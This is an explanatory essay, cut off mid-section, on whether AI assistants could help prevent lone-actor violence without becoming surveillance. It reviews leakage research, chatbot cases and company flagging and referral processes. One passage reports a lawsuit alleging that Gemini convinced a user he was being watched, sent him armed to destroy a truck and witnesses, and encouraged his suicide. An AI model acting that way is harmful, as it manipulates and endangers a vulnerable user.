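# Whether Conversational AI Could Help Prevent Lone-Actor Violence Without Becoming Surveillance

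## Lone-actor violence and the ways an assistant could intervene

Lone-actor violence means attacks that one person plans and carries out without direct help from others. Some attackers tell another person beforehand, and some now tell a chatbot. Suppose a man tells an assistant that he wants to kill people at his former workplace. The assistant will reply, and the company that runs it may do nothing more, have an employee read the conversation, or tell someone else, such as a parent or the police. Any of these responses might prevent an attack. But most people who write such things will never attack anyone, and every step beyond the reply reveals something about a private conversation to someone the writer did not address. The question is whether an assistant could help turn the few who might attack away from violence without becoming a system for monitoring everyone who uses it.

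### Who counts as a lone actor

Researchers disagree about how to define a lone actor. Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder reviewed 109 empirical sources in *Lone-Actor Terrorism* and found two continuing disputes. The first is about outside support. Some definitions exclude anyone directed by a group, while others include people whom a group trained and commanded, as long as they attacked alone. The second is about whether the motive must be political or religious, or can also be personal. The broader definition of motive is more useful for a question about chatbots, because a man enraged at a former employer and a man enraged at a government may type much the same thing. Here, a lone actor is a person who plans and carries out an attack without direct help from others, whether the motive is ideological or personal.

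Research supports that wide reading. Many scholars now treat lone-actor terrorists, mass shooters and school attackers as variants of "lone-actor grievance-fuelled violence", a term used in *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence* (Clemmow, Gill and colleagues, 2020). The case for grouping them began with comparisons. Kenyon and colleagues describe one between politically motivated lone attackers in the United States and school shooters. Both groups had planned in advance and had histories of grievance, depression, despair and suicidal tendencies. They differed significantly only in age and marital status. Another comparison found that suicide terrorists and rampage, workplace and school shooters had similar family, work or school troubles, and a crisis shortly before the attack. The common picture is of someone who feels wronged, whose life then gets worse, and who plans, contrary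 to the popular idea that such attackers "just snap".

Clemmow and colleagues tested the grouping in a different way. They clustered 183 American offenders (68 lone-actor terrorists and 115 solo mass murderers) by similarity, without using those labels. They did this separately for five aspects: long-standing traits, recent stresses, preparation, ties to other people, and leakage, which means telling a third party, before an attack, of an intent to harm a target. They then checked which clusters the terrorists and mass murderers had fallen into. Every cluster included both types, and the two overlapped a good deal on every aspect.

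The terrorists and mass murderers were not alike in every way, and the differences matter to anyone designing a response. Nearly half of the terrorists, but only 19% of the mass murderers, fell into a "stable" cluster, in which few people were unemployed and none showed chronic stress. A quarter of the mass murderers, compared with 6% of the terrorists, belonged to a cluster of people with troubled relationships, most of whom felt ignored or uncared for by someone important to them. Terrorists tended to prepare more and to leak more about their intentions. Many of these "lone" attackers had ties to others before the attack, especially the terrorists. Only 16% of the terrorists had no recorded tie to any network or accomplice, compared with 60% of the mass murderers.

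These figures need some caution because the data come from court papers and news reports, and the coders entered "no" wherever the sources were silent. A "low stress" offender may therefore be one whose troubles went unreported. The clusters for traits, stress and preparation were also only fair by the researchers' own measure of fit. Even so, the grouping seems to include at least two rather different types of people. One is in visible distress and might respond to what a counsellor offers. The other is outwardly steady, committed to a cause and busy with a plan, and an assistant that waits for signs of despair could easily miss him. Demographics will not identify him either, since the closest Kenyon and colleagues came to a profile was that lone-actor terrorists tend to be male and under fifty.

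Attackers of either kind are very rare. The 68 terrorists in the American dataset date from 1990 to 2016 and the 115 mass murderers from 1990 to 2014, or about seven offenders a year in a country of roughly 300 million people. This is an undercount, because a mass murderer had to kill at least four people to enter the dataset, which excludes many school attacks. But even ten times as many would be a tiny share of the population. Lone attacks have also been a small part of terrorism. Kenyon and colleagues cite a count across fifteen countries in which lone attacks made up 1.8% of terrorist incidents, though it stops in 2010, before the lone attacks in Europe and the United States that drew most of the recent attention.

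Three statistical terms help explain why the rarity of attacks matters. The base rate is the share of a population with a given trait, here the share of users who will attempt an attack. A false positive is a person whom a system flags as dangerous but who would not have attacked anyone. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, and it can be low even for an accurate system when the base rate is very low.

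### Existing services an assistant might copy

Threat assessment is one of several services already available to people worried about violence. Professionals judge from behaviour whether someone is moving towards an attack, and they manage that risk. Clemmow and colleagues point out that attacks are so rare that predicting them from fixed traits is close to impossible. Researchers have therefore proposed structured professional judgement, in which an assessor works through set factors but reaches a conclusion about the particular case. An AI company's reviewers could use the same factors, though they usually have little more than a transcript to apply them to.

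A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service where trained people answer someone in acute distress. It is the closest parallel to a late-night chatbot conversation, because the person in trouble makes contact and decides how much to say.

Tip lines take reports about somebody else, often anonymously, and staff pass the serious ones to a school or the police. They depend on bystanders, meaning relatives, friends, classmates or colleagues who notice warning signs.

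An off-ramp programme helps a person drawn to violence turn away from it through counselling, mentoring or practical help. This takes longer than a crisis call and cannot start until somebody brings the person to the programme, which an assistant might conceivably do.

### Five possible responses

An assistant and its maker can respond in roughly five ways, which differ mainly in who learns about the conversation. Most of the examples concern ChatGPT because OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure for that system in some detail.

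The least intrusive intervention is a reply in the conversation itself. The model can decline to help with a plan, ask what has happened, try to calm the person down and urge him to speak to someone he trusts. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions or tactics that could enable violence, while still discussing violence as news or history without the operational detail. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems to be fixating on violence, and that it might pause the account after several such chats. None of these responses requires informing anyone except the user. However, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes meant to catch risk that emerges over time, and a system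 can only answer more carefully because of last week's messages if it has kept some record of them.

The next step is the hand-off, in which an assistant passes a user to a human service. In the weak form, the assistant shows a phone number, as ChatGPT does with local crisis resources when someone is in distress. The service then learns only what the user chooses to tell it, and nothing if he never calls. In a stronger form, the assistant would connect him directly and, if he agreed, send the counsellor a summary of what he had told it so that he didn't have to start again.

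An assistant can also advise a bystander. For example, a woman might write that her brother has begun to praise a past attacker and has stopped going to work, and ask what to do. The assistant can suggest how to talk to him and whom to call. Nobody outside the chat learns anything unless she acts on the advice, but the company now holds an account of a man who may never have used its product and has no chance to correct it. For that reason, this response ranks as more intrusive than a hand-off, even if it looks gentle.

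The fourth response is to notify someone the user or a parent has chosen. It is the first in the sequence in which a company employee normally reads the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the version for adults. The user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this contact. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way.

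Parents of teenagers with linked accounts already received similar alerts about self-harm. In July 2026 OpenAI added one for violence, which notifies a parent if it deactivates their teenager's account for breaking its rules on violent threats or acts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. For adults, Trusted Contact covers harm to oneself but not to others, so the man in the opening example could not have arranged for ChatGPT to alert his brother about what he typed. OpenAI's published procedure includes very little between giving an adult who talks of killing others a crisis number and involving the police.

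Police referral, in which a company itself decides to give a user's identity and conversations to law enforcement, is the most intrusive of the five interventions. At OpenAI, automated systems first flag a conversation or account, and trained reviewers read it in context. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A limited number of cases go on to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. A referral does not require the user to have named a target, a method and a time. However, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy.

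*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) relays press reports about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of talking to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that investigators received only what he typed, not ChatGPT's answers.

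Such referrals are largely a matter of company policy. A duty to warn would go further by legally requiring companies to alert a potential victim or the police about a dangerous person. The debate over whether AI companies should have this duty intensified after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, because OpenAI employees had reviewed the attacker's account beforehand and the company had not called the police, as The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports.

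### Reacting, reading and receiving

Surveillance here means routine monitoring of people's communications in order to judge, influence or control them as identifiable individuals. Public argument about chatbots tends to apply the word to three different practices: a model responding to its user, a company's staff reading selected chats, and a government collecting them. When OpenAI's practice of referring users to the police drew attention, Futurism quoted a blogger who recalled Edward Snowden's disclosures about American intelligence and thought it reasonable to suspect that ChatGPT was already forwarding interesting material to the government. Confusing these practices does harm because people say or ask less when they believe someone is watching them, even if no one is (the chilling effect). A man who thinks every message goes to the police may never tell the assistant what it would need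 to know to offer him help.

When a model responds to what a user tells it, software has processed the words much as it would process a request for a recipe. The effect can stay inside the chat, and no person has formed an opinion of the user.

OpenAI scans chats across its service with classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and other detection tools, and its staff read what these tools flag. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the material, and a former reader who felt the work was like reading people's diaries. Under the definition of surveillance, the monitoring is routine for users in general, and the judging of an identifiable individual begins once a flag leads a reviewer to an account. Most of the penalties that follow, including bans for violence, involve only the company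 and the user.

The state becomes involved only when it receives a conversation, but it can then do what a company cannot, such as search a house or hold a man for 54 days. A company may volunteer conversations, or the authorities may request them. OpenAI has been making the first route easier, and in a February 2026 letter to a Canadian minister it promised direct points of contact with the country's police for its referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data between January and June 2026, 620 requests for other data and 28 emergency requests. In the following three months, the company made more than 200 referrals of its own, which it does not break down by country, type of threat or outcome. The periods differ, and a request is not a disclosure. Still, if those rates are typical, OpenAI now approaches the police about its users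 more than twice as often as governments ask it for what users have written, even counting every emergency request as a request for content.

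## What attackers reveal beforehand, to people and to chatbots

An assistant can respond only to what someone types into it, so its chance of preventing an attack depends on how often future attackers reveal their intentions and whether they reveal them to a chatbot. Researchers have studied disclosure to other people, which they call leakage, since about 2000, mostly by searching the records of past attacks for earlier statements of intent. Their estimates of the share of attackers who leak range from under half to almost nine in ten. The evidence about chatbots consists of only a handful of cases, some of them disputed.

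### How many attackers tell someone

One of the lowest estimates of how often attackers reveal their intent comes from a large and carefully checked sample. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) examined 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, in attacks that killed at least four people in a public place. Coders worked from diaries, manifestos, court transcripts, medical records and press reports, and coded every case four times. They counted as leakage any communication to a third party, before the shooting, of an intent to do harm. Of the 170 attackers, 79 (46.5%) leaked, but only 35 of those threatened a shooting. The other 44 spoke of violence in more general terms, so a listener or classifier looking only for talk of a shooting would have missed more than half of those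 who leaked.

Of the 79 attackers, 52 revealed their intentions in person and only ten, or about 13%, did so online, although the sample includes cases from decades before the internet. They told a colleague or boss in 15 cases, a wife or girlfriend in 14, a bartender or waitress in five, a mental health professional in three, and the police in two.

Attackers aged 20 or under leaked far more often than older ones (18 of 21, compared with 61 of 149). Of the 13 who attacked primary or secondary schools, 12 leaked. That is a small sample, but the US Secret Service found a similar pattern in 37 school shootings. At least one other person knew beforehand in 81% of them.

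Most other studies found higher rates than 46.5%. They include studies of active shooters (people who open fire in public, whatever the death toll) by the FBI, of mass murderers by Silver, Horgan and Gill, and of lone-actor terrorists by Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014). Three others have rather unusual samples. *Are the Deadliest Mass Shootings Preventable?* (Lankford, Adkins and Madfis, 2019) covered only the 15 deadliest American cases of a twenty-year period. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) used court records of people convicted over plots inspired by Islamic State. *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) started with shooters already known to have shown warning signs.

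| Study | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 US mass shooters, 1966–2019 | Any stated intent to do harm | 46.5% |
| FBI | US active shooters, 2000–2013 | Openly expressed violent thoughts or intent | 56% |
| Silver, Horgan and Gill | 115 US public mass murderers, 1990–2014 | Some form of leakage | 58% |
| Gill, Horgan and Deckert | 119 people who committed or planned lone-actor terrorism | Family and friends knew of a specific intent | 64% |
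| Rose and Morrison | 31 people convicted in the US, 2014–2019 | Support for violence, intent or details of a plot | 84% |
| Schildkraut and colleagues | 175 US mass shooters with known warning signs, 1999–2024 | Violent thoughts, intentions or plans told to others | 86% |
| Lankford and colleagues | 15 deadliest US mass shootings, 1998–2018 | Violent thoughts or intent | 87% |

Much of the variation in reported rates comes from how studies define leakage. Gill, Horgan and Deckert's sample alone yields three different rates. Other people knew of the person's commitment to an extremist ideology in 79% of cases, family and friends knew of a specific intent in 64%, and somebody knew details of the preparation in 58%. Counting knowledge of the ideology would give a rate about a third higher than counting only knowledge of the preparations. Rose and Morrison also counted statements of support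 for Islamic State, but this hardly affected their result, because 25 of their 26 leakers had also revealed an intent to commit violence.

Leakage also varies by type of offender. Clemmow and colleagues found more of it among terrorists than among mass murderers. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, concluded in 2016 that lone-actor terrorists often announce their intent.

Researchers also find more leakage in cases that were investigated more thoroughly. Columbine, Virginia Tech and Sandy Hook led to long official inquiries, whereas a less notorious shooting may have left only a few newspaper articles. This difference may partly explain the 87% figure for the deadliest attacks and Peterson and colleagues' finding that leakers killed 8.5 people on average, compared with 6.1 for the others, though deadlier attackers may in fact talk more.

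The 86% figure is easy to misquote. Schildkraut and colleagues identified 378 people who had committed mass public shootings between 1999 and 2024, but analysed only the 175 for whom records confirmed warning behaviour or leakage. Of those, 150 had leaked. In a companion paper on the data, *Introducing Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings (SISMS)*, Schildkraut, Greene-Colozzi and Martaindale (2026) warn against treating such figures as base rates for mass shooters in general. If none of the other 203 leaked, the share for the whole group would be 40%, and any leakage the records missed would raise it.

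Rose and Morrison's rate is probably too high for a different reason. Undercover FBI agents had been in contact with 22 of the 26 people who leaked and with none of the five who did not. Some of the leakage therefore consists of what suspects told agents they took for fellow sympathisers. Most of these people had also talked to others, and the rate falls to 71% if those who confided only in supposed sympathisers are not counted as leakers. The sample is also broader than the term "lone actor" suggests, since only 12 of the 31 people were acting entirely alone and the rest belonged to pairs or trios.

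Allowing for all this, about half of American mass shooters seem to have told someone beforehand. The young school shooters among them nearly always did, and lone-actor terrorists probably tell someone more often than mass shooters generally do.

Leakage can help prevent an attack only if someone who learns of it acts. Of the 150 leakers whom Schildkraut and colleagues studied, 121 told someone in speech or by text message, and 55 posted openly online (some did both). Friends, parents and colleagues were the most common listeners. The researchers could confirm that someone had reported the leakage in only 66 cases. Forty-five of these reports reached the police, and one reached an anonymous tip line. Even listeners who are willing to act may each know too little. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Leveraging Social Networks to Prevent Mass Public Shootings* maps 76 people around a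 single attacker and describes so few links among them that they had little chance of combining what they knew.

### Plots that came to nothing

Most of these figures cover only attacks that happened, so they leave out people who leaked their plans and were then stopped. Rose and Morrison's sample includes failed plots. Only two of their 26 leakers began an attack, compared with three of the five who kept quiet, presumably in part because agents found the people who talked. But an undercover agent may also draw out plans that would otherwise have faded, and some of the other 24 leakers might never have attacked anyone even if nobody had intervened.

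Averted shootings give clearer examples of a listener making the difference. In 2019 students at an American university saw a 19-year-old's guns and reported him to campus security, and police then found ammunition and detailed plans with a timeline in his dorm room, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2022). Hagy (2026), in *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage*, describes a Maryland teenager who had outlined two school shootings in a document. He told someone he had met in hospital about it, and that person went to the police, who arrested him in April 2024. Reports from the public expose two-thirds of foiled mass-shooting plots, according to a National Institute of Justice figure quoted in WKBW's *In most cases of school shootings, shooter exhibits warning signs, report finds*. Young people may be easier to stop as well as more likely to reveal their plans. *Assessing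 leakage-based mass shooting prevention* (2024) compared foiled and completed attacks that all involved leakage, and found that younger offenders' plots were foiled more often.

Studies of completed attacks understate how often plotters reveal their plans beforehand, because they leave out people who were stopped after doing so. Studies of foiled plots have the opposite bias, because the police rarely learn of a plot if the plotter has told no one.

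A count of leakers also doesn't show how much time each leak left for others to act. Before the shooting at a Buffalo supermarket, the gunman told 15 people of his plans in a private chatroom, according to Psychiatric News. The man who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh posted only one message that qualifies as leakage, and *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* places it about a minute before he began, too late for anyone to do much with it.

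A larger problem is that these rates, even if exactly right, measure how many attackers talked beforehand, while a company that runs an assistant needs to know how many of the people who talk this way will attack. The second share can be tiny even when the first is high, because angry, joking and despairing people also say such things, and studies that start from attackers leave them out.

One partial exception, *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization* (Brown, Smith and colleagues, 2024), compares extremists with each other. It analysed 119,473 social media posts by 26 right-wing extremists who were later convicted of extremist offences and 48 with similar views who were not. Hateful or ideological content did not distinguish the convicted group, but talk of violent action, planning and logistics did. The groups are small, the offences were not all attacks, and some of the 48 may have offended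 without being caught. Still, the result suggests that interest in the practicalities of violence is a better guide to who will offend than the strength of someone's hatred. This is a problem for anyone screening chatbot conversations, because a practical question can look like any other request for information.

### A cry for help or a bid for fame

Peterson and colleagues tested two explanations for leakage, the puzzling tendency of some attackers to reveal their plans beforehand. If leakage is a cry for help, it should be more common among attackers who were suicidal or had been in treatment. If it is a bid for attention, it should be more common among those who wanted fame, planned elaborately, staged the attack as a performance or took an interest in earlier shootings.

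They fitted a separate logistic regression for each explanation to estimate how each factor changes the odds of leaking (the number who leaked divided by the number who did not) while holding other factors constant. In the raw figures, 36 attackers with a history of counselling leaked and 13 did not, which gives odds of about 2.8. Among the rest, including two whose history is unknown, 43 leaked and 78 did not, which gives odds of about 0.55. Dividing 2.8 by 0.55 gives an odds ratio of about 5. After adjustment for age, race, place, year and other mental health factors, the ratio was 7.0 for counselling and 3.7 for attackers who had been suicidal before the shooting. Attackers motivated by psychosis had lower odds of leaking, with a ratio of 0.3. In the fame model, none of the fame-related factors was clearly associated with leakage.

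These results favour the cry for help, though less strongly than the ratios suggest. The 95% confidence interval is 2.0 to 24.8 for counselling and 1.0 to 13.6 for suicidality, and the second barely excludes no association. The study had little chance of finding support for the fame model, because only 12 of the 170 attackers had a recorded fame motive. Eight of those 12 leaked. Elaborate planning, a performance element and an interest in past mass violence were all associated with more leakage until the researchers adjusted for other factors.

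The association between leakage and counselling may also have more mundane explanations. A school or employer may send someone to a counsellor because he has made threats, in which case the leakage came first. Better-documented attackers will also tend to have more of both on record, because the coders treated missing mental health information as a "no".

Hagy reached a different conclusion about fame in a study of 319 people who carried out non-Islamist terrorist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. Fame-seekers were about three times more likely to leak than other offenders, and people obsessed with mass violence about seven times more likely. However, her narrow definition of leakage includes using social media during the attack, so a fame-seeker who livestreamed a shooting would count as a leaker even if nobody had any warning. Her broad definition includes extremist symbols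 and an obsessive interest in another extremist, so it is not very surprising that everyone who claimed inspiration from an earlier attack or attacker met it.

Both explanations can be true of the same person. The Maryland teenager wanted to set a record for killings and had also been hospitalized for homicidal thoughts. Distress appears to be more common. In *Cumulative and co-occurring strains among mass public shooting perpetrators*, Schildkraut, Greene-Colozzi and Martaindale (2026) recorded fame-seeking in 16.6% of 175 shooters and psychiatric concerns, a category that includes suicidality and past treatment, in 64.6%. The study had no comparison group of people with similar troubles who never attacked anyone.

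The cry-for-help explanation fits ideological attackers less well. *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* (Sarma, Carthy and Cox, 2022) combined studies of terrorists and found that 17.4% had been diagnosed with a mental disorder at some point in their lives, compared with an estimated 29% of the general public. The rate may be higher among lone actors. Among Rose and Morrison's cases, 16 of the 19 people with no reported mental illness leaked, as did 10 of the 12 with a diagnosed or suspected one. Rose and Morrison suggest that people who confided in supposed sympathisers may have done so partly to advance a plot.

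The choice between help and punishment depends partly on this dispute. Peterson and colleagues allow that punishment may suit an attention-seeker, but argue that criminal charges could deepen a suicidal person's crisis and that a bad response will discourage others from speaking. Peterson and Densley (2026) make a broader case in *Trends and Recommendations*, based on 198 American mass shootings up to 2025. More than a third of the attackers killed themselves during the attack, and another fifth provoked a lethal police response. Peterson and Densley therefore see many of these attacks as suicide crises that also involve violence towards others. They want prevention to rely on voluntary engagement, families and personal introductions to services, with the police available for imminent threats.

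That policy is plausible, but the regressions do not test it. Everyone in the sample went on to attack, including the 49 with a history of counselling, so the regressions can show who talks but not what would have stopped them. Still, punishment is unlikely to deter attackers who want fame, because someone who expects to die famous has little reason to fear a suspension from school.

For an assistant, the overlap between suicide and violence may matter more than which explanation is right. Schildkraut and colleagues found that 41% of the shooters they studied had mentioned suicide or self-harm in what they leaked, and 49% had talked of killing people. Suicidal and violent statements may be part of the same crisis, but OpenAI handles them separately by limiting Trusted Contact to self-harm.

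### What people have told chatbots

Few attackers are publicly known to have used a chatbot beforehand, and they used it for different things. The best-documented American case is the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and injured six. WCTV, a Tallahassee television station, obtained the accused man's ChatGPT conversations from a state attorney's office, and Mother Jones describes them. He had expressed suicidal thoughts and asked what happens legally to school shooters and when the student union was busiest. Three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to operate his gun, and ChatGPT answered.

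The logs show what he typed and the replies he received, but not whether those replies made the attack more likely or more deadly. He was still the alleged attacker when Mother Jones published its account. OpenAI says it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, found an account it believed to be his and gave the information to the police. By then the information could help only the investigation. On the day, the question about the student union could have come from someone who wanted to avoid the lunch queue, although the messages are clearly connected in hindsight.

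In May 2025, a boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. Mother Jones cites a CNN report, based on court documents, that he had made hundreds of ChatGPT queries over nearly four months, some about mass killings. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) puts the period at six months. Court documents are firmer evidence than claims in a lawsuit, but the published accounts describe him doing research and do not mention him confiding in the chatbot or asking it for help.

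Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, killed himself in 2025. A wrongful death suit filed against Google in March 2026 alleges that its Gemini chatbot professed love for him, persuaded him that federal agents were watching him, and sent him armed to the area around Miami International Airport in September 2025 to destroy a truck and any witnesses. No truck appeared, and Gemini then allegedly encouraged his suicide. Google responded that the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its models are not perfect, according to an opinion article in The New Republic. If the allegations are true, the violent plan originated in Gemini's replies, and Gavalas had no intention of his own to leak when the conversations began. A safety system that examined only his messages could have missed the source of the danger.

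Before Jaswant Singh Chail broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill the Queen, he exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot he treated as a partner on the companion app Replika. A British court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2023.

Mother Jones interviewed five leading threat assessors in the United States and Canada, most of them anonymously. Several described a growing number of serious cases in which someone preoccupied with violence had been using a chatbot. One had recently seen half a dozen, most involving a risk of workplace violence, and thought that technical answers gave insecure people a feeling of power. Andrea Ringrose, a practitioner in Vancouver, calls the pattern "facilitated fixation", in which a vulnerable person looks for validation of his feelings and can also get a plan of action within minutes. These practitioners are experienced, but they gave few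 figures and see only people whom somebody has already reported. One practitioner also cautioned that such cases do not prove that the technology alone can cause violence.

### Whether telling a machine counts as leakage

Leakage, by definition, requires a third party, but researchers have interpreted this fairly loosely. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* treats an internet audience as a third party, and Schildkraut and colleagues include class assignments and artwork among the channels of leakage. In all these cases, another person could come across the message and worry about it, which is often not possible with a chatbot. As Mother Jones points out, members of the public can notice and report a social media post, but usually only the AI company has access to a conversation with its chatbot.

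A man who tells a chatbot that he wants to kill his colleagues is doing what leakers do, perhaps for the same reasons. But his words reach a third party in the ordinary sense only when a person reads them, as OpenAI's reviewers did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations. Until then, although the chatbot replies, his words are closer to a diary entry.

Much of what attackers type is not leakage under either interpretation. Asking when a building is busiest, for example, belongs in the separate category that Schildkraut and colleagues use for research and planning. Rose and Morrison had similar trouble classifying plotters who discussed details with supposed sympathisers, which could be leakage or simply planning. They kept those cases, partly because most of the plotters had also talked to other people. Chat logs are harder to classify because one conversation can contain a confession,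 a research question and a plea for company.

The argument for having an assistant offer help rests largely on users who reveal distress or intent, and a user who asks only practical questions has revealed neither. For the same reason, half of mass shooters may have told someone beforehand, but this older leakage rate cannot be assumed to apply to what attackers tell chatbots.

### A new chance to notice, or a missing friend

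Attackers could become easier to notice if they tell chatbots things they would otherwise have told nobody, but harder to notice if they confide in chatbots instead of in a girlfriend or colleague.

Varga emphasises the second danger. He argues that plots used to come to light because somebody saw something, and that friends and relatives also push back against extreme ideas. A chatbot tends to agree with its user, and outsiders see nothing of the conversations until very late. Varga developed a product that monitors conversations with AI for signs of radicalisation, so he has a stake in this argument. His cases also support it less than he suggests, because other people sometimes saw plenty of warning signs even though officials could not see the chats. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, had posted such signs on social media and was already known to the police.

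The cases that threat assessors described to Mother Jones suggest otherwise. One assessor had handled a half-dozen, and in those the chats were discovered only after investigations had begun for other reasons. These people had evidently alarmed somebody before anyone read their conversations, and the chats then added to what investigators knew. These cases cannot settle the matter, however, because a person who confided only in a chatbot would probably never have come to an assessor's attention.

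The arrival of the internet is a partial precedent for chatbots. Peterson and colleagues found leakage in 43.5% of attackers before 1999 and 48.5% from 1999 onwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Schildkraut and colleagues' more recent sample, most leakers still told someone in speech or by text, though many also posted online. So social media does not seem to have replaced telling people. But a post still has human readers, and it does not offer its author the immediate, sympathetic reply that a chatbot can.

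An attacker who leaks his plans because he wants fame gets no audience from a private chat, so he still has to boast or post somewhere else. One who leaks them because he wants help may feel helped by a chatbot's kind reply, and may then never tell the person who could have taken his gun away. If leakage is mainly a cry for help, the people most open to intervention may also be the most likely to confide in a chatbot instead of a friend. That is a reason for an assistant to encourage a user to talk to somebody he knows, even when he seems content to talk to the assistant.

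How much would be lost depends on what the friend would have done. As far as the records show, many listeners told nobody, and a long chat history might contain details that were scattered among dozens of acquaintances. But a company can notice this only if it examines the conversations, and for some users it may not. One AI industry source told Mother Jones that paid business accounts are often a "total blind spot", because companies sell them with a promise to examine conversations only in exceptional circumstances. OpenAI alone has more than nine million users on such plans.

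Researchers could test whether telling a chatbot replaces telling people by checking if attackers who used chatbots told fewer people than similar attackers who did not. Schildkraut and colleagues plan to add attacks through 2026 to their data in 2027, and expect the expanded data to allow comparisons between cases with and without documented leakage. Researchers would still need the chat logs, which so far have mostly become public through prosecutions and lawsuits.

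## Telling a real threat from anger, fiction and curiosity

A man who types that he wants to kill people at his former workplace may mean it, or he may be venting about losing his job or drafting a thriller. A company has little except the text to tell these users apart, and it must first find them among a vast number of conversations that have nothing to do with violence. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they do this. Neither description includes the rate at which the company mistakes a harmless user for a dangerous one, or the reverse.

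### From software to investigators

OpenAI's process has up to three stages. In the first, software examines what people write and how they behave across the service. The simpler tools listed in OpenAI's April 2026 account include a blocklist, which catches items the company has already prohibited, and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. Neither is much use against a threat that someone has phrased in his own words, so OpenAI presumably uses classifiers for that, along with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

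Developers can base a classifier of this kind on a page of ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers written safety policies to use as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model anyone can download. The policy and the model together act as the classifier, so developers can change what it flags by rewriting the policy.

In the second stage, a trained reviewer considers the flagged conversation and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI uses people for this because software may detect a worrying signal but miss intent or nuance. The reviewer judges whether the user has broken the rules and whether they may commit violence. The two judgements can differ, since a graphic threat made as a joke may break the rules even though its author is harmless.

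In the third stage, the deeper investigation, mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI does not list the structured criteria its staff use to rate risk, and it gives no error rate for any stage. It has promised to publish a report on its safeguards in early 2027 but, as Rijo points out, has not said which measurements the report will contain.

Anthropic's first stage looks similar. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are specially prompted or fine-tuned versions of its Claude model. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one type of violation. When one detects a problem, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from replying. Staff also investigate patterns of violations across an account. The description covers misuse in general and doesn't specifically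 address people planning attacks alone.

A recent arrest suggests that Anthropic follows much the same steps as OpenAI in handling violent threats. *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes a Florida arrest report in which Claude's safety systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office, a person reviewed them, and the police became involved. Anthropic had not confirmed the case. The woman arrested faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the company has published no threshold for such referrals.

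The closest thing to a public error rate comes from appeals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* records 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but only 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. These figures cover bans for every reason, including use from unsupported countries, and Anthropic does not report violence separately. Even separate figures for violence would be a poor measure of accuracy, because many people who lose an account unfairly never appeal, and appeals don't reveal threats that were missed.

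### Writing down what counts as a threat

Software and reviewers both need a rule about which messages count. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) contains a detailed one, written for labelling messages in research. A message counts if the user explicitly threatens, plans or expresses a desire for physical violence against other people, now or in the future, or asks for methods. The rule excludes past intentions, fiction, video games, role play, metaphor, self-harm and violence directed at the assistant.

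These exclusions are sensible, but each one leaves a gap. A man who presents his plan as the plot of a novel would escape the rule as long as the labeller believed him. The rule also excludes pasted documents that the user has addressed to someone else, so a threatening letter to a former wife might not count. But a parent who says he is going to spank his child does count. The rule's example of a matching message is a single furious sentence saying that some hated group will die, with no plan or named victim. The rule is probably good enough for finding violent statements, but it cannot identify the few people who will attack.

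An O'Reilly article on AI systems that report their users points out that planning a murder and writing a murder mystery are obviously different, but an AI or a person can only guess which one a user is doing. It concludes that nobody can write reasonable rules for every situation. *Behavior Associations in Lone-Actor Terrorists* (2020) observes that most people with extremist views pose no security threat, so beliefs are no easier to use as a warning sign than words.

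### Long conversations and several accounts

In the Florida State University case, the question about the student union looked harmless on its own, so software could have detected the danger only by connecting the question with the man's other messages.

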